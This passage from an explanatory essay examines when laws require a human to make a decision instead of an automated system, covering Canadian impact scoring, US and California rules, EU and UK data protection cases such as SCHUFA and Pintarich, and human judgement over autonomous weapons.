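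However, the level comes from a questionnaire about the whole project, which the department fills in itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may take 15% off its risk score.

Suppose Maria's system scores 95 risk points:

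95 / 169 = 56%, which is level III.

If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, it passes the 80% threshold, and the result becomes

(95 × 0.85) / 169 = 48%, which is level II.

The directive would then let the system refuse Maria without a human decision, even though losing the benefit would hurt her just as much. The discount can have this effect only for projects that start between 51% and about 59%. The discount is defensible to the extent that the mitigation questions cover things that reduce harm, such as audit trails and a way to appeal. But Maria could appeal only after the refusal, and she might have to wait for the appeal without an income.

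Safeguards that a department adds later don't change the level by themselves. It has to complete a new assessment.

Under this formula, a severe impact alone doesn't guarantee a human decision, although the descriptions of the levels suggest that it would. Questions about the decision and its impact carry at most 60 of the 169 points, or 36%, so a project with the worst possible answers to all of them and no other points would be at level II. This is unlikely in practice, since a system that makes grave decisions about people will usually also score points for the personal data it uses.

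Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk, it means that not knowing about a possible harm lowers the score and makes full automation easier to justify.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at impact levels III and IV. At levels I and II, it proposed that people take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. It would also have required departments to record overrides and use them to find faults, and required a senior official to give standing approval for even the lowest-level systems.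 The assessment tool's May 2026 guidance still links the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

### Judges in China, and life and death at UNESCO

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions, a policy document for the country's courts, on the use of AI in the judicial system. Under the opinions, AI output may serve only as a reference, and judges make the rulings and answer for them. This rule doesn't depend on a risk score or on how far the technology develops.

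Adjudication is therefore a non-delegable decision, and the opinions are a close official counterpart to the Non-Delegable Core. They reserve the judge's role for humans whatever the stakes, so a dispute over an unpaid restaurant bill needs a human judge just as a murder trial does. In Canada, by contrast, a machine could make a federal decision as minor as the restaurant bill.

Judges may decline the system's help, but their supervisors may also use its output as a reference. This could make judges less free to disagree with the output, because a judge who departs from it might expect questions from a superior who has seen it.

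In 2021, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is much broader but doesn't bind states. It recommends that, as a rule, people not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human make the final decision where effects are irreversible or hard to reverse.

The Recommendation lets people choose to cede control in limited contexts because a system works better, as long as they remain responsible. Some flexibility is unavoidable because a device like an implanted defibrillator has to deliver its shock without approval. The patient may be unconscious and will die during any delay. Doctor and patient made the decision when they chose the implant. But if that choice counts as a human determination, a general could try to argue that switching on a weapon a week before it fires counts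 as one too.

### Oversight in Washington, refusals and dismissals in California

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It classes AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. If an agency refused Maria's claim mainly because of an AI system's output, the system would meet that definition. The agency would have to arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give her access to human review and an appeal. The memorandum doesn't require a person to make the original decision, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of its requirements for a particular use.

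California goes further in a few fields. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide for a health insurer whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. If the law banned only denials, an insurer's software could still leave a request pending for months, or cut twelve physiotherapy sessions to four, without formally refusing anything.

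Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. That wording is hard to apply to a standing authorisation like the hospital drug committee's, because professionals used their judgement when they granted it.

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), an employer's duties under the act depend on how heavily it relies on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses someone.

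Suppose a warehouse's software scores workers on speed and recommends dismissing one of them, Daniel.

- If the employer relies *solely* on the score, the dismissal is unlawful.
- If it *primarily relies* on the score, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the score or other information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
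- If Daniel's manager dismisses him mainly because she saw him drive a forklift dangerously, and the score only adds to her case, the duty to corroborate doesn't arise.

The boundary of the middle category is unclear because the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer has an incentive to describe the score as one factor among several, because then it doesn't have to corroborate the score or give Daniel written notice.

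The rule on evidence also has a gap, because it lets a reviewer rely on "the data that was collected or used" to produce the output, and that data may be wrong. Suppose Daniel's handheld scanner was faulty and recorded only half of the parcels he packed. A reviewer who compares his score with the scanner's log will find that they agree, and she may confirm the dismissal in good faith. She would need to speak to his supervisor or look at the scanner to find the mistake.

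Corroborating a decision also requires less of the reviewer than making one. She has to ask whether the evidence supports the output, but not whether dismissal is a fair response to slow work or whether a warning would be enough.

The law is narrower than its sponsors first wanted. Newsom vetoed a bill of the same name in 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, as well as independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The legislature also removed a worker's right to sue for damages and the references to "deactivation" (shutting a worker out of an app-based platform), as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. That leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A large employer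 would pay much less for a violation than for a reviewer's salary, so the law's effect may depend on what other relief prosecutors can seek.

### What makes a government reserve a decision

| Rule | What triggers it | What the system may do | What a person must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Articles 14 and 26 | A use or product that the Act treats as high-risk | Decide, unless other law forbids it | Oversee, with power to reverse |
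| EU, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Propose a match | Two people confirm it, with exceptions |
| Canada, levels I and II | A low or moderate impact score | Decide | Nothing in each case |
| Canada, levels III and IV | A high impact score | Recommend | Make the final decision |
| China, 2022 court opinions | A court ruling | Provide a reference | Judge, and answer for the ruling |
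| US, M-25-21 | A significant effect on rights or safety | Decide or recommend | Oversee, and review on appeal where appropriate |
| California, SB 1120 | Medical necessity in health insurance | Assist, but not deny, delay or modify care | A clinician determines necessity |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal | Supply the main reason, but not the only one | Corroborate the output |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Life and death, or effects that are hard to reverse | Assist | Make the final determination (not binding) |

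Severity matters almost everywhere, but it more often leads to a requirement for oversight than for a human decision. The EU and the US federal government identify systems that affect people's rights, but mostly let agencies choose whether a person decides each case. Canada's higher impact levels and UNESCO's Recommendation treat hard-to-reverse effects as a reason for a person to decide. China's opinions apply regardless of severity or reversibility because they concern who may exercise a court's power.

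Reversibility is hard to judge from the decision alone. If Maria has savings, a wrongful refusal means some months of worry until the agency pays her back, but if she has none, she may lose her home. Canada assigns the level to the system, so Maria gets the same procedure in both cases. The level is also the same for an applicant whose claim is hopeless and for one whose claim is so strong that any officer would grant it in a minute.

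### Reserving only the refusals

Several of these rules apply only to decisions that go against a person. SB 947 covers dismissals and discipline but not pay rises, and the EU's limit on police use of recorded footage concerns adverse decisions. SB 1120's ban on software covers only denials, delays and modifications, though the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity in general for clinicians, which could be read as covering approvals. Canada's levels III and IV reserve the whole decision for people, even when it grants a request, but at the higher levels departments owe clients an individual explanation only when they deny them something or take regulatory action.

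Reserving only refusals for people saves a great deal of work. If a system handles 1,000 claims and recommends refusing 200, people decide only those 200, and the other 800 applicants get their money sooner. However, nobody checks for mistaken grants. This arrangement is reasonable when a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong grant, as with a disability benefit.

Requiring human approval only for unfavourable decisions is a poor safeguard when a favourable one can hurt someone else, as with a gun licence, or when both answers are dangerous. For example, requiring a doctor to approve every order to stop a blood thinner would protect patients from strokes if the system wrongly stopped the drug, but it would not protect them from bleeding if the system wrongly continued it.

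A system can also deprive people of aid without rejecting them. Nowak proposes that software for allocating humanitarian aid may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". If the money runs out halfway down the queue, the households at the bottom get nothing, and a reviewer working from the top may never see their files. Nobody has tested how often this would happen, because Nowak has so far trained the model only on synthetic data.

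Togo's Novissi aid programme used mobile-phone data to rank households and find the poorest 29%. According to Nowak, it missed 53% of eligible households in a rural evaluation. Togo's geographic alternatives would have missed more, between 55% and 67%. But a household that the ranking excludes loses the aid even if no one issues a refusal. A right to human review of refusals would help that household only if the law counted its exclusion as a refusal.

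### Whether the system's confidence counts

None of these rules makes the final say depend on the system's confidence. Suppose the system reports 99% confidence that Maria's claim should fail and 55% confidence that another applicant, Tom, should be refused. An officer must decide both claims at Canada's level III, while the system may decide both at level II. SB 947 requires the same corroboration whether a dismissal score came with 99% confidence or 55%.

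How well a system performs has slightly more influence. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about the algorithm and how the system performs for different groups of clients, so a better system could be assigned a lower level. But the department answers those questions for the system as a whole before it goes into use, so the answers don't vary by applicant. Under China's court opinions, the ruling stays with the judge however much the technology improves.

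Where a rule permits automation, an agency may use confidence scores. At level II, it could let the system decide Maria's claim and send Tom's to an officer. The directive neither requires nor forbids this, and whether it would be sensible depends on how well calibrated the scores are.

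## When does the law treat a score as the decision itself?

Most of these rules work only if someone can tell whether a system made a decision or merely advised the person who made it. An agency that must have an officer decide Maria's claim will say that he did, because he signed the refusal. Courts have had to test claims like this, and they have done so in different ways. Courts in Australia looked at what an official had thought about, those in the European Union at how closely banks followed a score, and those in Wisconsin at the reasons a judge gave.

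### Powers that officials may not pass on

In countries whose public law derives from England's, the rule against delegation normally requires someone who holds a power under a statute to exercise it personally. If a statute lets a minister cancel a licence, the minister can't hand that choice to a consultant unless the statute permits it. A related rule protects discretion. Officials may have a policy, but they may not apply it so rigidly that they ignore whatever is unusual about a case.

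The rule on discretion can make a decision unlawful even when a person signs it. Suppose the agency handling Maria's claim tells its officers to refuse every claim that the system scores below 40. An officer sees that her claim scored 38 and signs the refusal. He had the authority to refuse it, but he treated the score as binding when the statute gave him a choice, so Maria could challenge the refusal.

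No minister could personally make every decision that statutes assign to him. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal considered a wartime order, signed by a senior official, to requisition a food factory. Lord Greene held that when an official acts under a minister's authority, the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and would also answer for giving important work to an official too junior to do it.

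Lord Greene assumed that the official had exercised judgement. That assumption is disputed for software, so his reasoning may not extend to it, although a minister could answer for choosing a bad system much as he would for choosing an incompetent official.

### A letter that nobody read

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer named Celantano discussed the debt with both men, then entered some details into a template. A computer generated a letter from the template, and it went out before Celantano had read it.

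In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and it eventually waived only a small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to waive the rest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him two to one. The majority agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay but not about waiving the interest, which he wrongly believed he had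 no authority to waive.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He compared Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it for mistakes. He thought letting an agency disown a letter because its officer had meant something else would undermine administrative law. He also argued that the legal idea of a decision can't keep depending on human thought when government departments already rely on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The majority replied that such mix-ups would be rare, which Kerr doubted. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

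The majority's test seems to support the view that software alone cannot decide. But it also lets agencies disown outputs they regret, since the evidence that nobody had decided came from the tax office's own employee. The test could help Maria if a system refused her claim and no officer considered it, because she could argue that the agency still owes her a decision. But she might then have no decision to challenge in court. The majority accepted that their account of a decision may not fit every legal issue, so a court could still review the refusal.

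### Permission from a legislature

A legislature can remove the need for a mental process. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make certain migration decisions. The Act then treats the program's decision as the minister's. Kerr pointed to a similar provision in Australia's law on registering business names.

The rule against delegation therefore bars only delegation without permission, and Parliament can give that permission in advance for a whole class of decisions. Under the Non-Delegable Core, by contrast, no parliament could legitimately hand certain decisions to a machine. Section 495A makes the minister answerable for the program's decisions, but this may mean answering for a decision that no person considered, which Carltona never required of anyone.

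### When a prediction becomes a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

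An organisation escapes Article 22 if its system only recommends and someone else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies that score to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman identified as OQ asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

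In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument. It worked through the three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
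3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases.

If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the law treated only the lender as making the decision, OQ could request that information only from the lender, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would not have to explain them to her.

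SCHUFA had produced only a prediction and hadn't even recommended a refusal. The score became a decision because of what banks did with it, so a supplier can't establish that its system "only recommends" by saying so in a contract or product description. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information at a bank whose staff examine each application themselves.

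Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding about how banks behave. As with the police officers in Durham, frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove that staff are obeying it. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. It could measure the score's effect by having other staff assess the same applications with the scores hidden. If they refuse 970, the score changes little, but if they refuse only 600, it accounts for roughly 380 refusals.

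The ruling's reach is also less clear when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it. The court was worried about a gap that arose because one company could explain the score while another made the final decision. A bank that builds its own model can do both, so a dispute would more likely be about whether its staff took a real part in each refusal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list when organisations may make solely automated decisions, and would let them use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree. The proposal keeps the requirement of a "decision" based "solely" on automated processing, so it would not directly undo the SCHUFA ruling, but it would make it easier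 for a lender to argue that an exception applies.

### A score that a judge may consider but not obey

American courts have tried to limit how much weight a score gets instead of ruling on whether it counts as the decision. Prosecutors in Wisconsin alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools". He imposed consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

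In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the secret formula behind his risk score, and that a prediction about a group was no basis for sentencing an individual. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports must also carry warnings, for instance that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

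The permitted and prohibited uses of the score are hard to separate. A judge who concludes that supervision in the community would be unsafe has largely ruled out probation, and the usual alternative is prison. The score can therefore contribute to a finding that sends someone to prison, even though the judge is not allowed to use it to decide whether to imprison them.

Checking whether a judge obeyed them is even harder. Loomis's judge said later that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it little or no weight. Yet at sentencing he had listed the score among his reasons for considering Loomis an extremely high risk. Both statements could be true, since a person can sincerely cite a reason that didn't change the result. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if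 nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Still, the judge was describing a situation that never arose, and he did so after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

An appeal court can read a judge's reasons, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges who consider a risk-assessment tool to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. But Loomis's two charges carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years, and a judge could justify many sentences within that range from the crime and the offender's history alone. Good reasons for eleven years don't show that the judge would have given eleven without the score. The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar point in a ProPublica report that appears in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. He said that, all else being equal, a high score makes it much less likely that someone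 will receive the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

A court could check more directly whether the score determined the sentence by having the judge write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score. A judge who wrote eight years and then imposed eleven would have to explain the three added years. Loomis doesn't require this. Another partial check is how often people disagree with the tool. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to do so in about 10% of cases. Judges who never disagreed would invite suspicion, though that wouldn't prove the score had decided any particular defendant's sentence.

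### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when no person took a meaningful part in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful human involvement.

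Treating a score as the decision now has milder legal consequences. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation that automates a significant decision must inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

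Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation may only fully automate a significant decision that relies even partly on such data if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A cancel button that nobody ever presses might be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, though it would be a weak basis for claiming meaningful involvement.

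The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that the draft requires human involvement to be active, not token. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that human review should be timely and competent.

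Organisations can misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as decision support. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the mistake is, but it is an understandable one. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully interviews the other 100. She is involved in hiring, but she took no part in the 900 rejections.

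The EDPS defines meaningful oversight differently, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, though it says it is not interpreting the law. By that definition, a doctor who studied every case but never improved on an excellent system's decisions would not be exercising meaningful oversight. Under the UK Act, the test is whether she took a meaningful part in the decision, which she could do without ever changing the outcome.

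### Telling a recommendation from a decision

These sources concern different legal questions in different countries, and no court applies them together. But they suggest four things to ask when an organisation claims that its system only recommends.

1. Has someone with the power to do so allowed the system to decide? If so, as under section 495A, its output can be a decision.
2. Did a person with authority reach a conclusion about this case before the output took effect? The majority in Pintarich looked for this, and it is a natural reading of the UK test.
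3. Can that person give reasons, apart from the output, that would support the result? Loomis requires this of judges.
4. Across many cases, how often would the results differ if people didn't see the output? This is a way to test the reliance that mattered in SCHUFA, and to check whether the answers to questions 2 and 3 are believable.

A doctor receives a system's recommendation to stop a patient's blood thinner, opens the record, and sees that the patient's blood count has dropped for three days. She approves the order for that reason, so the decision is hers even though she agreed with the system. If doctors on her ward accept 196 of every 200 such recommendations, the hospital has a reason to hide the system's output in a sample of cases and compare the doctors' decisions, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't make her decision the system's.

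Another doctor has forty seconds and a one-line summary, and clicks "approve" because the system reports 97% confidence. Kerr would probably call this her decision, because she had authority and appeared to exercise it. Under the majority's approach in Pintarich, it would depend on whether she had reached any conclusion about stopping the drug. A data protection regulator could well find that the system made the decision. The high confidence doesn't help the hospital, because the score in SCHUFA was also a probability.

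When the system withholds a dose at three in the morning under the drug committee's standing authorisation, the system makes the decision. The committee reached a conclusion about a class of patients weeks earlier, but nobody has considered this patient. In the UK, that would probably count as a solely automated decision based on health data, so the committee's permission alone would not be enough. The hospital would also need the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis that meets the public-interest condition. It could avoid these requirements by having the system page the doctor on call, provided she looks at the patient's record before she answers.

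## Who may authorise force when an AI system proposes the target?

Deaths from a mistaken air strike can't be reversed on appeal, unlike the loss of Maria's benefit or the refusal of a loan. Even so, US policy doesn't clearly require a person to approve every attack that an AI system proposes, and neither does the text on autonomous weapons that governments agreed at the United Nations (UN) in September 2026. Both call for human judgement, but a commander can apply her judgement to a single target or to a whole area of possible targets.

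Suppose an officer, Captain Lind, faces an enemy armoured column in a valley with two villages. She has attack drones and software that recognises vehicles, and she could use them in four ways.

| What Lind does | What the system does | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies images of one vehicle and approves a strike on it | Proposes the vehicle, then strikes it | In the loop |
| Chooses eight tanks that her scouts have found at a crossroads | Finds those eight again and strikes them | Approval of a specific group |
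| Permits attacks on any tank in the valley for two hours | Picks out the tanks and strikes them | Standing authorisation |
| Watches a screen with a cancel button | Decides what to attack and when | On the loop |

Lind can use her judgement in all four. In the third, she may spend an hour making sure the villagers have left, but she still doesn't know which vehicles the drones will hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes this as a general problem with autonomous weapons, since the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

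### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NDTV, which carried a Bloomberg News report on US targeting policy in June 2026, notes that this standard falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

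The quoted wording sets a requirement for weapon design. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike or specify what level of judgement is appropriate.

This flexibility makes sense because a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, may have only seconds to fire. The captain's decision to switch it on may be the only judgement anyone has time to make. That may be enough on the open sea but not in a harbour full of fishing boats. Requiring approval for every shot could make the gun useless in both places.

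The disadvantage is that outsiders can rarely show that a weapon breaks the rule. Both Lind's approval of a single vehicle and her two-hour permission for the valley could count as an appropriate level of judgement. People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes this disagreement as a critical gap.

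The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. According to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, the memorandum also requires a review every year.

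In Edwards's summary, the memorandum calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, "steerable and controllable", and protected from unauthorised interference. The summary lists no separate requirement for human judgement over the use of force. Controllability is different, because it concerns whether a system does what people tell it to do. Lind's drones could obey every instruction and still choose their own targets, if someone instructed them to.

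### AI that initiates and people who monitor

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg revealed the changes two months later. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It predicts a change to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

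This would put people on the loop. The change matters for the same reason it did with the hospital's cancel button. If Lind is busy on the radio for a minute, the attack now goes ahead.

When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. On the same day, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

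These statements don't contradict the doctrine, because they describe the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The doctrine is also vague about which actions AI would initiate. They could include pointing a camera at a road, which few people would object to software doing alone. But the chapter says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", so it evidently refers to more than camera control.

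The official's assurance depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical. If only the order to fire counts as critical, software could still choose which 50 of 5,000 vehicles a commander considers, much as the hiring system did with job candidates.

The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also says that relying on AI poses moral and legal dilemmas that require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. It holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. But a commander who has four seconds to cancel an attack has little of the control that would make it fair to blame them.

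Anthropic, which supplies AI tools that run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after objecting to removing people from these decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons". The company also held that humans should make the final decision to use force, an objection that would remain even if the technology became reliable.

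### The argument from speed

The doctrine's reason for expecting more autonomy is speed. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A force that needs a person's approval for each action is slower than one that doesn't.
2. In some fights, the slower side loses.
3. Adversaries are building forces that don't wait for approval.
4. So the US must be ready to fight without it.

The argument is convincing for defence against incoming weapons. Suppose 20 drones will reach Lind's position in 60 seconds. If she needs six seconds to check and approve each shot, she can stop only ten. If she has given her defence system a standing authorisation to shoot at anything that flies towards her position at attack speed, it may stop all 20. Approving each shot would add little, since almost nothing that behaves like this is a civilian aircraft.

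Premise 2 is much weaker for other targets. A barracks or a radar station stays where it is, so a targeting team usually has days or weeks to check it. An attacker who wants to hit many such buildings at once has reason to check the list early. The argument therefore supports a standing authorisation for a narrow class of defensive actions, but gives little support for one that covers targets in general.

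The race described in Premise 3 gives both sides a reason to agree on limits. If both armies stop waiting for human approval, neither gains an advantage in speed, and one mistaken attack could trigger an automatic response before anyone has reviewed it. But each army would be worse off if it alone kept waiting for approval. An agreement would also be hard to verify, because a software change is enough to let a drone attack without human approval.

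Faster systems can weaken human judgement even if nobody removes the approval step. According to the doctrine, AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and raise the tempo of operations. If software sends one officer 200 proposals an hour, she has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to check much.

Whether autonomous weapons would harm more civilians is partly an empirical question. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that people will struggle to predict and limit what these weapons do. This matters because international humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that such weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference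 of the High Contracting Parties*. A weapon might do so if it recognised tanks better than a frightened gunner does. But Russia gave no figures, and recognising tanks well wouldn't show that a weapon can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender.

### Why the order of two words mattered

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. At the 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to start negotiating new law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The US proposed a code of conduct instead.

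In 2023 the members gave a Group of Governmental Experts the more modest task of agreeing on the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like "appropriate levels" in the US directive, "context-appropriate" allows the human role to vary with the weapon and the place. By August 2026 the draft required human judgement and control and listed specific measures, including assurances that only a human could change a system's targets and mission parameters, and a means of deactivating the system.

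At the final session, delegates argued over whether "judgment" or "control" should come first. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a participant from the South Korean group PEACEMOMO, reports that "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The US was the main supporter of the change, followed by the UK, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep judgment first.

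Egypt's delegate argued that the order of "judgement" and "control" mattered because control means something only if someone has exercised judgement. If "control" came first, he said, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended linking "human" to both words. In the final order, it is attached only to "judgement", so a government could argue that software may supply the control.

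Ireland and Norway did secure an additional sentence stating that, however control works, people need to judge which measures will ensure compliance with humanitarian law and then carry them out. OhmyNews gives as examples limiting the area and time in which a drone operates and ensuring that someone can stop it if civilians appear. Lind could arrange all of this before her drones take off. She would therefore need to judge the conditions of the attack, and the sentence seems compatible with a standing authorisation for the valley.

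### What counts as choosing the target

According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the group also agreed on a description of the weapons it was discussing: one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The text makes an exception for a "specific group of targets".

Pakistan's delegate feared that this exception would leave the rule with little effect. If a profile such as "people who carry weapons" could count as a specific group, a machine could choose whom to kill and still fall outside the description. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the ICRC asked for the wording "group of specific targets" instead, but their request failed.

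The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to close the gap by reading an interpretation into the record. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, a group is specific if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined it, such as a particular formation. The exception doesn't apply if people give the system only a category and it picks the targets within that category. Lind's eight tanks at the crossroads are a specific group, but "any tank in the valley" is not. This distinction is sensible, but it appears in the chair's statement, and a government that dislikes it can point out that the disputed words remain in the text.

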